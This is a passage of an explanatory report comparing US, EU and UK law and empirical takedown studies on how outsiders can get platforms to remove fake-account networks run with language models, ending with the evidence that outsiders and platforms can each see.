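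Repealing Section 230 would have a limited effect on AI-run networks, because a platform would still be liable only if some other law made it so. Someone who sued X over the Clemson network would have to identify a legal wrong, and there probably wasn't one. Repeal would matter more for networks that defame or defraud people. It would reopen the argument that Zeran lost, so a platform that knew about a defamatory post might have to remove it or face a lawsuit.

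### Copyright, the American exception

Section 230 does not cover copyright, which has its own safe harbour. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, protects a platform from paying damages for its users' infringements if it removes infringing material after a valid notice and meets some other conditions.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a takedown notice must identify the copyrighted work and the infringing copy, with enough detail for the platform to find the copy. The sender must sign it, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use. They must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that they own the copyright or act for the owner. A researcher who finds a stolen photograph on a fake profile therefore can't send a notice without the owner's permission.

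The platform must then remove the material "expeditiously" and tell the user who posted it. The law sets no specific deadline, though the Copyright Office says large companies should generally act faster than small ones. A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice. The platform must then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice or counter-notice can be liable for the other side's losses and legal fees.

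This procedure would be useful against fake accounts if it covered them. In a counter-notice, the user must give their name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of an American court. A real person can do that, but the operator of 300 fake accounts would have to reveal themselves or lie under oath. The copyright owner can subpoena the identity of whoever posted the material, but must first swear to use it only to protect their copyright. Platforms must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, so an operator could lose an account after several notices.

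A platform may still ignore a notice. It then risks losing the safe harbour and has to defend itself under ordinary copyright law. The Supreme Court made that defence much easier in March 2026.

The case involved Cox, an internet provider that had received more than 163,000 infringement notices and cut off only a handful of customers, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* (2026). A jury had ordered Cox to pay Sony and other music companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. A provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service for that purpose, as the law professor Ronald Mann explains in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*. The music companies had to show that Cox had actively encouraged infringement or offered a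 service tailored to it, not just that it knew about the infringement. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) adds that the Court read the DMCA as providing extra defences, so losing the safe harbour doesn't make a provider liable.

Mass Law Blog's *Why Bother With the DMCA?* (2026) argues that platforms can now ignore copyright notices without consequence. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed that Cox should win, similarly warned that the majority's reasoning made the safe harbour obsolete. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, the law professors Cotropia and Gibson (2026) think the decision mischaracterised precedent but was good on balance because it clarified a confused area of law.

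Courts are still working out what the ruling means for social media. Cox sold internet connections, whereas X stores posts and shows them to people. Music publishers had sued X in 2023 for failing to remove infringing videos they had reported. Two days after the ruling, X argued in its *Notice of Supreme Court Decision and Request for a Status Conference* (2026) that, despite this difference, the publishers' one remaining claim now had no legal basis. The publishers dropped the case in July, on terms that neither side disclosed, according to Complete Music Update's *As the music publishers drop their big copyright lawsuit against X* (2026).

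But a photographer's lawsuit against X has survived so far. He says he sent more than 100 notices and the company did nothing. A federal judge in California let the case continue because Cox, unlike X in the photographer's account, had at least tried to discourage infringement, Frankfurt Kurnit reports. The judge had to assume at that stage that the account was true, so the decision doesn't establish that X is liable, but it does suggest that ignoring specific notices remains risky. Even so, data on copyright notices from before March 2026 reflect a stronger legal threat than American platforms face today.

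### The European Union: notice of something illegal

Under Article 6 of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a platform isn't liable for illegal content its users post if it doesn't know about the content or removes it quickly after finding out.

Article 16 sets out how an outsider can give a platform that knowledge. Platforms must offer an easy electronic way to report illegal content. In a proper notice, the sender says why the content is illegal, gives its exact location, includes a statement of good faith and normally provides a name and email address. The platform must confirm receipt, decide without undue delay or arbitrariness, and tell the sender what it decided. In the United States, someone who files an ordinary report of a fake account on X has no comparable rights.

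A notice establishes that a platform knows about illegal content only if a diligent platform could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A post that promises to double people's bitcoin might pass this test. A network that is illegal only because of who secretly pays for it would probably fail, because the platform would have to investigate the payments first. The knowledge also covers only the specific item in the notice, so a valid notice about one fraudulent post doesn't oblige the platform to look for the operator's other accounts, even though the outsider who reported it would want that.

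As in the United States, losing the safe harbour doesn't by itself make a platform liable. Someone must still have a claim against it under EU or national law. But even if nobody sues, regulators in the EU can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching the DSA, including by failing to handle notices properly.

Illegal content is anything that breaks EU law or a member state's law, either in itself or through the activity it relates to. Most AI-run networks don't break these laws, since EU law doesn't generally prohibit inventing a persona and expressing a political opinion through it. A notice can therefore prove that 500 accounts are fake and still have no effect under Article 6.

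Some networks do break the law, most obviously by committing fraud. Impersonation can also be illegal when an account poses as a real person rather than an invented voter. In France, for example, it is a crime to assume someone's identity in order to disturb them or damage their reputation. Some of the TikTok accounts that Democracy Reporting International flagged used the names and pictures of real politicians, so a notice about them might have had a legal basis, depending on the country and the intent.

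Sanctions provide a third route, perhaps the easiest for outsiders to use. In 2022 the EU banned the distribution of content from RT and Sputnik, two Russian state media outlets. If an AI-run account reposts an RT video, the person reporting it can point to the original and doesn't have to establish who runs the account. But an operator can avoid this by having a language model rewrite the same message as an ordinary person's opinion.

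In *Russmedia* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice took a much stricter view of a platform's duties than the US court had in *Zeran*, where AOL kept its protection despite repeated complaints. Someone had posted a false advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian website, presenting a woman as offering sexual services and including her photographs and telephone number. The website removed it within an hour of her complaint. The court ruled that the operator should still have checked before publication whether the advertiser was the woman herself, and that it couldn't use the hosting safe harbour to escape its duties under data protection law. The case involved an advertising marketplace and sensitive personal data, and lawyers disagree about how far the judgment extends to social networks. The ruling offers little help against personas that use no real person's data.

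Article 14 of the DSA comes closer to covering ordinary fake accounts. It requires platforms to be "diligent, objective and proportionate" when they apply and enforce the restrictions in their own terms. A researcher could argue that a platform which bans inauthentic accounts but ignores well-documented reports of them isn't being diligent. The argument is reasonable, but Article 14 also mentions users' fundamental rights, so it supports a user whom the platform wrongly suspends as well. It doesn't require a platform to remove every account that breaks a rule, and it sets no deadline. One ignored report would prove very little, so a regulator would need evidence of a pattern, such as repeated tests with accounts known to be fake.

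Articles 20 to 23, on complaints, dispute settlement, trusted flaggers and repeat offenders, add further procedures without making inauthentic accounts illegal in themselves.

### The United Kingdom: foreign interference

British law covers some political influence networks directly. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes foreign interference a priority offence, along with terrorism, fraud and other serious crimes. Platforms must take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering content that amounts to such an offence. Once someone alerts a platform to such content, it must take the content down swiftly. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

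A report of foreign interference therefore has real legal force, provided the content meets the definition of the offence in the National Security Act 2023. It has three main elements:

- **Prohibited conduct.** This includes misrepresenting one's identity or purpose, so posing as a British voter can qualify.
- **An interference effect.** The person must intend the conduct to have such an effect, or be reckless about it. Interfering with how people take part in British politics is one example.
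- **A foreign power.** The person must act for a foreign power and know, or have reason to know, that they do, or must intend to benefit one.

An outsider can often show the first, for example when an account that claims to be a nurse in Leeds posts fragments of its prompt. The content and timing of the posts may support an inference about the second. The third usually depends on payments, instructions or login records that outsiders can't see. Linvill and Warren studied the Clemson network closely and still couldn't tell whether its operator was American. Showing that an account is run from abroad isn't enough either, since the operator may be a commercial spammer with no government backing. If the operator is British and works for a British cause, the offence doesn't apply.

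The platform must act if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present and no reasonable grounds to infer a successful defence. It doesn't need proof that would satisfy a criminal court. For content from a bot, the Act requires the platform to consider the conduct and intentions of the person who presumably controls it, so the operator isn't excused because a machine wrote the posts. The platform must also consider relevant information reasonably available to it, which could include its own login data.

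A careful report might therefore give the platform a reason to look at evidence the reporter lacks. But the reporter can't check whether the platform looked, and Ofcom supervises platforms' systems rather than ruling on each complaint. In practice, the duty gives Ofcom more leverage than it gives the person reporting the network.

### One network, reported three ways

Suppose a network of 300 accounts supports a political candidate with posts written by a language model. Twenty of the accounts each published one post promoting a bogus investment fund. Another 15 use portraits the operator copied from a photographer's website. A researcher reports all 300 accounts as spam and the 20 posts as fraud. The photographer reports the 15 portraits as copyright infringement.

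| Reported as | What the sender must show | Legal effect in the US | Legal effect in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (300 accounts) | The accounts break the platform's rules | None | No loss of safe harbour; Article 14 requires diligent enforcement in general |
| Fraud (20 posts) | The posts deceive people to get their money | Usually none, because Section 230 blocks most claims against the platform | The platform must remove the posts quickly or risk liability, if the fraud is clear |
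| Copyright infringement (15 portraits) | The photographer owns the pictures and didn't permit their use | Removal preserves the DMCA safe harbour, though ignoring the notice is less risky since *Cox* | The platform must remove the pictures quickly or risk liability, if the infringement is clear |

In the UK, the fraudulent posts would fall under a priority offence, so the platform would have to remove them swiftly. The other posts would be unlawful only if they broke another law, for example because a foreign government was behind them.

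The report about the whole network has the least legal force. An EU platform could comply with the other two notices by removing 20 posts and 15 pictures, while leaving all 300 accounts active. It could then report that it had acted on every item in the legally binding notices. If it also suspended the 35 accounts involved, 265 of the 300 (88%) would remain.

Operators can also easily avoid copyright complaints. If they generate portraits with an image model instead of stealing them, there is no photographer to complain. They can likewise use a language model to write new text for every account instead of copying someone else's.

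### What the legal explanation predicts

Safe harbours can't explain why platforms under the same law respond so differently. Reddit removed far more of the accounts on Meta's list than X did, although Section 230 protects both companies. In the latest StratCom experiment, Facebook removed a much larger share of reported accounts than Instagram, although both have the same owner and legal protection. These cases mostly concern fake accounts in general, but nothing in the safe harbours would close the gap for AI-run ones.

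TikTok's removal rate for accounts that Democracy Reporting International flagged also roughly doubled within a few months, while the law stayed the same. If the European Commission's questions about the Romanian election caused some of that increase, a regulator's attention can lead a platform to remove more accounts even when the notices have no legal force.

The absence of liability also doesn't explain why platforms remove any fake accounts. X suspended nearly all the coordinated accounts that Ichikawa and colleagues found, though it could probably have left most of them up without any legal risk in the United States. Section 230 lets a platform ignore a report with little legal risk, but the platform still needs some other reason to ignore it, such as the effort of checking it or doubts about the evidence.

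If legal liability drives platforms' behaviour, notices with legal force should succeed far more often than reports of broken rules. A higher success rate alone wouldn't prove this, because a copyright notice also comes from an identifiable person, points to one item and is often easier to verify than a claim about a network. The two kinds of report would have to concern the same material, as in an experiment on X that reported images as either copyright infringement or non-consensual nudity. *Cox* offers another test. If American platforms removed infringing material mainly because they feared lawsuits, they should have become slower or less willing to do so after March 2026, at least where no other country's law still gave them a reason to remove it.

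## What research on takedown notices found about response and error

The best evidence that legal force matters comes from an experiment in which researchers reported identical intimate images to X under two different procedures. Similar studies cover hate speech, fraud, copyright and malware. None of these studies measured reports of AI-run account networks, so all their figures describe comparable cases.

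### Identical images, two kinds of report

Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, used an image model to create nude pictures of five women who don't exist. They ran the faces through facial recognition and reverse image searches to make sure none resembled a real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, for a total of 50 posts. They reported the 25 posts from five of the accounts as copyright infringement and the other 25 as non-consensual nudity, which X's own rules prohibit. They reported each post separately, in the name of the woman in the picture.

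X removed all 25 images reported as copyright infringement within 25 hours. Over the next three weeks, it removed none of the 25 reported as nudity, and it never replied to those reports. X also temporarily suspended the five accounts named in the copyright notices and emailed them details of the complaint, but took no action against the other five.

The two groups differed in the reporting procedure. A copyright notice has the DMCA behind it, while a nudity report at that time relied on X's willingness to enforce its own policy. The pictures, hashtags and accounts were practically the same in both groups, so X can't have found one group harder to recognise.

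The reports differed in other ways too. The copyright form required a postal address, a link to the original picture and a legal declaration. The nudity form required an official ID, which an invented woman doesn't have, so X may have had a reason to set those reports aside. The copyright reports were also longer, because X had responded to a short notice in a trial run by asking for more information. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole copyright procedure and can't show how much of that effect comes from the fear of a lawsuit.

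The sample is also smaller than it looks. X removed all the reported copies of a given picture within minutes of each other, which suggests that it made about five decisions instead of 25. But chance is still a poor explanation. If X would have acted on the same five of ten cases whichever form was used, the probability that random allocation put all five in the copyright group is 1 in 252.

The Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, now requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, and *Cox* has since weakened the legal threat behind copyright notices. If someone repeated the experiment today and X still favoured copyright notices, legal risk would be a less convincing explanation.

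In a preliminary test, the researchers posted copies of one image, first from two accounts and then from a single account, and reported only one copy each time. X left the other copy up in both cases. If X doesn't look for an identical picture on the same account, even a good report about one member of an AI-run network is unlikely to lead it to the other accounts, which all publish different text.

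### Trusted flaggers

Some trusted flaggers, whose notices of illegal content get priority under the DSA, have had high success rates. Debunk.org's *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work* covers 1,468 reports that the Lithuanian organisation sent to Meta between April and December 2025, mostly about fraudulent shops and investments, illegal gambling and banned medical products. Meta acted on 1,465 of them (99.8%) and removed 26,255 Facebook pages. Its decisions took 75.4 hours on average, but weekly averages ranged from about seven hours to nearly 14 days.

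The largest case was a coordinated network of thousands of Facebook pages, most of them posing as doctors or clinics, that advertised fake treatments for conditions from obesity to failing eyesight. Debunk.org sent 367 reports about them, and Meta removed 5,360 pages and about two million advertisements. Debunk.org doesn't say whether a language model wrote the advertisements, but in other respects this is the closest case to an AI-run account network in any trusted flagger's published results. It shows that Meta will remove thousands of fake identities because an outsider reported them.

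But the case against the fake doctors was unusually easy to prove from outside the platform. Meta keeps advertisements in a public library, so Debunk.org could collect them and look for pages promoting the same fraudulent websites. Selling a fake cure is also illegal, no matter who runs the page. Someone who reports 300 personas for praising a candidate has no library of the personas' posts to search and no illegal product to point to.

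The 99.8% is also a share of reports, so it doesn't measure how much of a network Meta removed. In another case, pages posed as Interpol, Europol and other authorities and promised refunds to people who had already lost money to fraud. Debunk.org found more than 1,100 such pages, and Meta removed 874 of them, less than 80%, after 105 reports. The network's advertisements often ran for only 6 to 15 hours, so many would have finished long before a decision that took three days. Removing the pages still stopped them from placing new advertisements.

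Other trusted flaggers have had far more mixed results. *Transparency Report 2025* (2026) lists the notices sent by e-Enfance, which runs France's helpline for young victims of online abuse. TikTok removed 83% of 1,021 reported items, Instagram 56% of 326, Snapchat 43% of 227, YouTube 35% of 52 and X 23% of 65. X responded to every notice, so a high response rate does not guarantee action. e-Enfance had the same legal status on all five platforms, yet its removal rate varied more than threefold.

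HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, has reported illegal posts both as an ordinary user and as a trusted flagger. Its lawyers checked the material beforehand in both cases, so comparing the removal rates gives some idea of what trusted flagger status adds. HateAid reported 301 items as an ordinary user between April 2024 and July 2025. According to its *Rights without reach* (2025), platforms removed 44% after a first report in 2024 and 47% in 2025. It reported 420 items as a trusted flagger between June and December 2025, and platforms removed 64.5% of them, according to its *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026).

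In 2025 Facebook removed 41% of the posts HateAid reported as an ordinary user and 95% (172 of 182) of those it reported as a trusted flagger. On X the rates were about 67% and 66% (48 of 73), respectively. The two sets of posts weren't the same, and most of the trusted-flagger notices to Facebook concerned insults, so the channel may not account for the whole gap there. But Facebook has a dedicated portal for trusted flaggers, while X has them use a general form that limits the entire argument to 1,000 characters.

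HateAid argued in every notice that the post broke German law, but Meta said it had removed 169 of the 172 posts for breaking Facebook's own rules. A legal notice can therefore get a platform to enforce rules that it might not have enforced after an ordinary report. This helps only if the material also breaks the law, since HateAid doesn't report posts that merely violate a platform's terms.

The Slovak organisation digiQ found a similar gap between channels. *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, a summary by the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), puts the removal rate for illegal content reported through expert channels at over 85%. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess the notices that digiQ sent as an ordinary user. TikTok took half an hour, but nearly 80% of the content stayed online. In a separate test of ordinary notices in Slovakia, Facebook removed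 6.1% and Instagram 12.1%, according to INACH's *DigiQ's Report on Notice and Action mechanism under Article 16*.

Reports sent through special channels don't always do better than ordinary ones. In late 2025 INACH (2026) coordinated a test for the European Commission in which organisations reported more than 2,000 cases of hate speech. Facebook removed 60.4% of what they reported as ordinary users but 35.5% of what they sent through its "trusted partner" channel, which is separate from the DSA's trusted flagger system. Instagram removed 39% and 17%, respectively. Organisations may save the special channel for cases where an ordinary report has failed. INACH's *Fact sheet No. 3* describes a similar pattern in Germany, where platforms removed most posts only after a follow-up report through a trusted channel or direct contact. If so, the special channel receives the hardest cases and looks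 less effective than it is, much as ordinary reports did in the StratCom experiment.

The 60.4% is surprisingly high, about ten times the share that Facebook removed when digiQ tested ordinary notices in Slovakia before the Commission's exercise. The languages and cases differed, which may explain much of the gap. But platforms also know that the Commission runs these exercises, and they may handle reports more carefully while one is under way.

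### Why the rates flatter the channel

A trusted flagger's removal rate can depend more on what it chooses to report than on anything the platform does. Point de Contact's *Rapport de Transparence 2025* (2026) gives the French organisation's overall removal rate as 97%, or 28,800 of 29,640 items. Most of the items reported (27,491) concerned child protection, a category that includes sexual abuse material, and all but 34 of these were removed. Of the other 2,149 items, 806 stayed up, a removal rate of about 62%. The overall rate also depends heavily on one web host, OVHcloud, and falls to 73% without it.

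Intimate images of adults were harder to get removed. INHOPE, an international network of hotlines, reports a removal rate of 64% in *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026). Whether such an image is illegal depends on the person's consent, which a moderator can't see. Point de Contact (2026) says companies often decide these images aren't "manifestly" illegal, which leads to long delays. Someone who reports an AI-run network has a comparable problem, because no single post reveals who controls the accounts.

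Platforms also treat some kinds of violation as more urgent than others, whoever reports them. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers classify 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, then checked five months later which were still online. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than neutral tweets, after adjusting for other characteristics. The difference for hate speech was too small to distinguish from zero. The figures include tweets deleted by users, and the tweets predate Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. The figures suggest that Debunk.org would have had a higher success rate than HateAid even if both had used the ordinary form, because it mostly reported fraud.

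Legal screening raises the rates further. HateAid's lawyers discard anything they don't consider illegal before the platform sees it, and Debunk.org's analysts review each other's work. The system should work this way, since platforms can give priority only to senders who are usually right. But the resulting 90% success rate applies to clear violations of the law, which most AI-run networks don't commit.

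### Notices that should have failed

These removal rates don't show whether the platform was right to remove the material. Research on copyright notices suggests that platforms are often wrong to do so, or at least that the sender often hasn't established a valid claim.

The standard work is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by the legal scholars Urban, Karaganis and Schofield. They drew a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests from an archive of more than 108 million, nearly all sent to Google's search engine over six months in 2013. In 4.2% of the requests, the material plainly wasn't the work that the sender claimed to own. At that rate, the archive would contain about 4.5 million such mistakes. Another 28.4% figure covers requests that raised clear questions about their validity, for example because the sender hadn't identified the material properly or because the use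 might have been lawful, though these requests weren't necessarily wrong. The study examined requests rather than removals, so its figures measure how often senders err. They are a fair estimate of wrongful removals if the recipient doesn't check requests carefully, but only an upper limit if it does.

Many recipients of takedown notices don't check the claims in them. In interviews with the same researchers, some companies said they removed material even when they doubted the claim, because they feared losing the safe harbour. Users seldom sent counter-notices, so the procedure for correcting mistakes did little in practice.

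A few early experiments tested recipients by sending them baseless complaints. In *How "Liberty" Disappeared from Cyberspace* (2004), Ahlert, Marsden and Yung put part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which is out of copyright, online with a British and an American internet provider. They then complained of copyright infringement in the name of an invented Mill foundation. The British provider took the text down. The American provider asked for the declarations that the DMCA requires, and the researchers stopped because they would have had to lie under penalty of perjury.

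In the same year Sjoera Nas of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, repeated the test with ten Dutch providers and a text from 1871 by the writer Multatuli. The page gave the text's date, but seven of the ten removed it after a complaint from a free email address. Rishabh Dara's *Intermediary Liability in India* (2011) describes flawed notices to seven companies in India, six of which removed more than the law required. All of these samples are small and old, and none of the companies was a modern social network, but they show that a false complaint can get content removed.

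The deepfake experiment on X is newer evidence of the same kind, although the researchers designed it for another purpose. They sent the copyright notices in the names of invented women with randomly chosen addresses. American law generally grants no copyright in a picture made entirely by AI, so there was probably no copyright to infringe. X still removed all 25 images and suspended the accounts. In the trial run, it had asked for more information when a notice was too short, which suggests that it checked whether notices were complete but not whether they were true.

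It is much less clear how often today's platforms remove lawful material after a report. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites data from the Future of Free Speech, a research group that tracked comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden for two weeks in 2023. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the comments that disappeared were legal. These figures aren't error rates, because commenters or page owners may have deleted some of the comments, and the platforms may rightly have removed others for breaking their rules.

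Platforms' own figures are more favourable. TikTok (2025) reported that its moderation was 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million items in the EU. If that means 0.8% of the removals were mistakes, TikTok wrongly removed about 220,000 items. The percentage doesn't measure how many violations TikTok left up.

Independent reviewers find many more mistakes, but they see only disputed cases. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms under the DSA, overturned the platform's decision in more than three quarters of its rulings up to August 2025, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. The overturned decisions included both wrongful removals and failures to remove. The Centre also ruled for the user whenever the platform didn't send it the content,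 so the figure partly measures how well platforms cooperated.

### Why hosts remove too much or too little

It may seem odd that one company removes 25 images on the word of people who don't exist and ignores 25 reports about the same images. A simple calculation shows how both can be the cheapest response. Let *p* be the probability that a report is correct, *L* the cost to the platform of leaving up a real violation, and *U* the cost of removing something legitimate. Without further checks, removal is cheaper if

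*pL* > (1 − *p*)*U*, or equivalently *p* > *U* / (*L* + *U*).

The right-hand side is the platform's evidence threshold, or how sure it must be before it acts. The threshold falls as the harm from ignoring a true report rises.

Suppose a platform receives two reports, each with a 70% chance of being correct, and a wrongful removal would do it 5 units of harm through complaints and lost users. The first is a copyright notice, and ignoring a valid one would do 100 units of harm. Removal then does less expected harm than ignoring the notice if the chance that it is correct is above about 5%, so the platform removes the material. The second reports a breach of the platform's own rules, and ignoring a valid report of that kind would do only 1 unit of harm. That raises the threshold to about 83%, so the platform leaves the material up.

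The platform could also review the report before deciding what to do. Even a perfect review can save no more than the expected cost of the mistake the platform would otherwise risk, which is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units for the copyright notice and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 units for the rule breach. If a review costs 2 units, the platform won't review either one. But if both kinds of mistake cost 100 units, a review would save up to 30 units, and the platform has good reason to pay for it.

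These numbers are invented, and no platform is known to decide this way. But the calculation fits much of the evidence, including platforms' quick response after a journalist gets in touch, since the prospect of bad publicity raises *L*. It also implies that a law that only punished platforms for ignoring reports of fake accounts would lead them to act on weaker evidence without making careful review worthwhile, so genuine users would lose their accounts.

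A legal threat works only on companies that take it seriously. *A Law of One's Own* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, tracked 70,502 web addresses that people had reported in copyright notices about intimate images. Only 4% of the pages were gone from their hosts within 48 hours, and fewer than half within 60 days. Most of the notices came from performers protecting commercial material. X had removed everything within 25 hours under the same law, but many of these pages were on small websites, some of them outside the United States. *L* is low for a host that doesn't expect a lawsuit, whatever the DMCA provides.

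### Better evidence or a better-known sender

Unlike ordinary users, trusted flaggers are known to the platform, and they usually send better evidence. Two experiments in computer security separated these advantages. The researchers reported websites that hackers had infected with malware, and the recipients were mostly free to ignore the reports.

In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (2012), Vasek and Moore randomly assigned infected websites to receive a detailed report describing what was wrong with the site, a minimal report or no report. Within a day, 32% of the sites with a detailed report were clean, compared with 13% of those with no report. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. Sites with a minimal report were cleaned up at roughly the same rate as those with no report.

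Of the sites that were sent detailed reports, 62% became clean, compared with 45% of the control group, so the reports added 17 percentage points. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the reports with the whole 62%. None of the trusted flaggers has a comparable control group, so some of the material they reported might have come down without them.

In *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, Çetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2016) tested whether the sender's reputation affects clean-up. They sent detailed reports about websites infected by the Asprox botnet from three senders: a private individual, a university and an established anti-malware organisation. The reports clearly improved clean-up, but they found no evidence that a better-known sender got better results. Clean-up was worse when the attackers had hidden the infection well,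 presumably because recipients looked for the problem and couldn't find it.

Both findings are encouraging for volunteers and small research groups, who can write a detailed report more easily than they can build a reputation. But the results may not carry over to social media. The owner of an infected website is usually a victim who wants the problem gone, while a platform doesn't necessarily benefit from removing an account. A technician can also confirm a malicious file by looking at it, but a platform can't tell from reading a post whether the same operator controls several accounts. Reputation may matter more when the recipient can't easily check the evidence, which would explain why HateAid did much better on Facebook as a trusted flagger even though its lawyers had screened both sets of posts.

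The forms can also prevent senders from providing detail. HateAid found that TikTok allows 400 characters to explain why something is illegal and YouTube only 200. One platform with such a limit told HateAid that some of its notices didn't give clear enough reasons.

### How long illegal material stays online

Even a successful report may come too late. Truong and colleagues measured delays using the DSA Transparency Database, in which platforms record their moderation decisions in the EU. They compared posting and removal dates for all of the more than 500,000 decisions from 2024 in which Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok or Snapchat had explicitly called the content illegal. They excluded X because its entries showed suspicious patterns.

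The researchers then fitted a curve to each platform's delays, assuming that the share of illegal posts still online after *t* days is *e*^(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is the average delay. They estimated *τ* at 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. On this curve, 31% of the illegal posts that TikTok eventually removes are still online after a week, compared with 80% on Facebook. The data contain more very long delays than the curve allows for, so the estimates are optimistic. The estimates also exclude illegal posts that a platform never removed.

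Removal delays varied greatly by type of content. On TikTok, the average delay was 1 day for material that endangers children, 10 days for hate speech and 54 days for fraud, the longest of any category the researchers measured there. Fraud is also the offence that AI-run networks are most likely to commit.

Truong and colleagues also simulated how illegal posts spread through a network of about 10,000 accounts. Views fell by about 60% when platforms removed the posts after a day on average. Once the average delay exceeded 46 days, removal had almost no effect on how much illegal material was in circulation. The model assumes illegal posts are as attractive as others, and it doesn't cover coordinated accounts that pose as independent users. But it supports the intuition that most of the benefit of a removal comes in the first hours.

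These delays are measured from the date of posting, not the date of a report. Platforms' transparency reports for 2024 give a median response of less than 24 hours after a notice. If that is right, most of the delay occurs before anyone reports the material or the platform finds it. The 41 days that digiQ's ordinary notices waited on Facebook are hard to reconcile with that median, though a company with a low median for all notices can still take much longer in a small country or on difficult posts. The database can't resolve the discrepancy because platforms don't have to record when they received a notice.

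For AI-run networks, the time before a report may matter even more. The Clemson network had been posting for months before NBC News contacted X, and even an instant response couldn't have undone that.

### The channels compared

The main results in the table come from different years, countries and kinds of material, so differences between rows don't measure the effect of the channel alone. Almost nobody has measured how many removals were wrong.

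| Channel | Legal force | Evidence supplied | Action rate | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice to X (Qiwei and colleagues) | DMCA safe harbour | Link to the original, address, legal declaration | 25 of 25 images within 25 hours | All 25 notices came from invented people |
| Nudity report to X (same experiment) | None at the time | Short statement; the form requires an ID | 0 of 25 images in three weeks | No removals to check |
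| Copyright notices to web hosts (Qiwei and colleagues) | DMCA, weak against foreign hosts | Links and a legal declaration | Under 50% of pages within 60 days | Not measured |
| Copyright requests, mostly to Google (Urban and colleagues) | DMCA safe harbour | Often automated lists of links | Not measured | 4.2% named the wrong work; 28.4% were questionable |
| Trusted flagger reporting fraud to Meta (Debunk.org) | DSA priority | Archived advertisements and shared websites | 99.8% of reports, after 75 hours on average | Not measured |
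| Trusted flagger reporting abuse of young people (e-Enfance) | DSA priority | Documented cases | From 23% on X to 83% on TikTok | Not measured |
| Trusted flagger reporting illegal speech and images (HateAid) | DSA priority | Lawyer's assessment | 64.5% of items | Platforms judged 28 of 420 items lawful |
| Ordinary notice of illegal content (HateAid) | DSA notice | Lawyer's assessment | 44% in 2024, 47% in 2025 | Not measured |
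| Detailed malware report (Vasek and Moore) | Usually none | Description of the infection | 62% clean after 16 days, against 45% without a report | Not measured |
| Ordinary report of a fake account (StratCom) | Usually none | One account at a time | About 10% within five days | Probably few false reports, since the researchers had bought the engagement |

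## Why an outside report often fails to prove its case

An outside report of an AI-run account network has to show that one operator secretly controls accounts that claim to belong to many people. This is hard to prove from the accounts' public posts, because the platform holds the records that could settle who controls them. Debunk.org had an easier task in showing that thousands of Facebook pages were selling fake cures, since it could use the pages' public advertisements as evidence.

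### What outsiders and platforms can see

In late 2025 Meta removed 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Facebook Pages that Iranian operators had used to target Americans, according to Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). The fake personas included a cartoonist from Albania, a campaigner for women's rights and an American with a doctorate in political science. A small group of accounts wrote the posts, and a larger group liked, shared and commented on them. An outsider could have noticed this pattern, but a real activist's fans behave similarly. The personas also used AI-generated portraits, which is suspicious but proves little, since some real people use them too.

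Meta also had technical records. Operators like these use separate devices and proxy servers, which make internet traffic appear to come from somewhere else. Meta still found signals linking the accounts to people in Iran, though it doesn't describe those signals in detail.

In one case, operators in China ran 154 Facebook accounts and 23 Pages, and presented some of them as belonging to Taiwanese volunteers. They wrote in traditional Chinese characters, as people in Taiwan do, and connected through Taiwanese IP addresses. They spent about $15,000 on advertisements, paying partly in Chinese yuan, which a Taiwanese volunteer would have little reason to use.

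Payment data doesn't always help distinguish fake personas from real people. Meta attributed a network of 45 accounts and Pages to the Pakistani military's public relations wing. The network's personas posed as journalists and activists from Balochistan, a Pakistani province, and the operators paid for advertisements mostly in Pakistani rupees. Real people from Balochistan would also have paid in rupees, so Meta presumably had other evidence.

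| Evidence | Can outsiders see it? | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Similar posts | Yes | Supporters of a cause repeat slogans |
| Posts at the same time | Yes | News and sport prompt many people to post at once |
| AI-generated or stolen portraits | Yes | Some real users hide their faces |
| Accounts that follow and repost each other | Yes | Friends and fans do this too |
| Shared devices | No | Families and offices share computers |
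| Shared network addresses | No | A whole university may use one address, and proxies hide the real one |
| Sign-up and payment details | Mostly no | Operators can buy or hijack other people's accounts |

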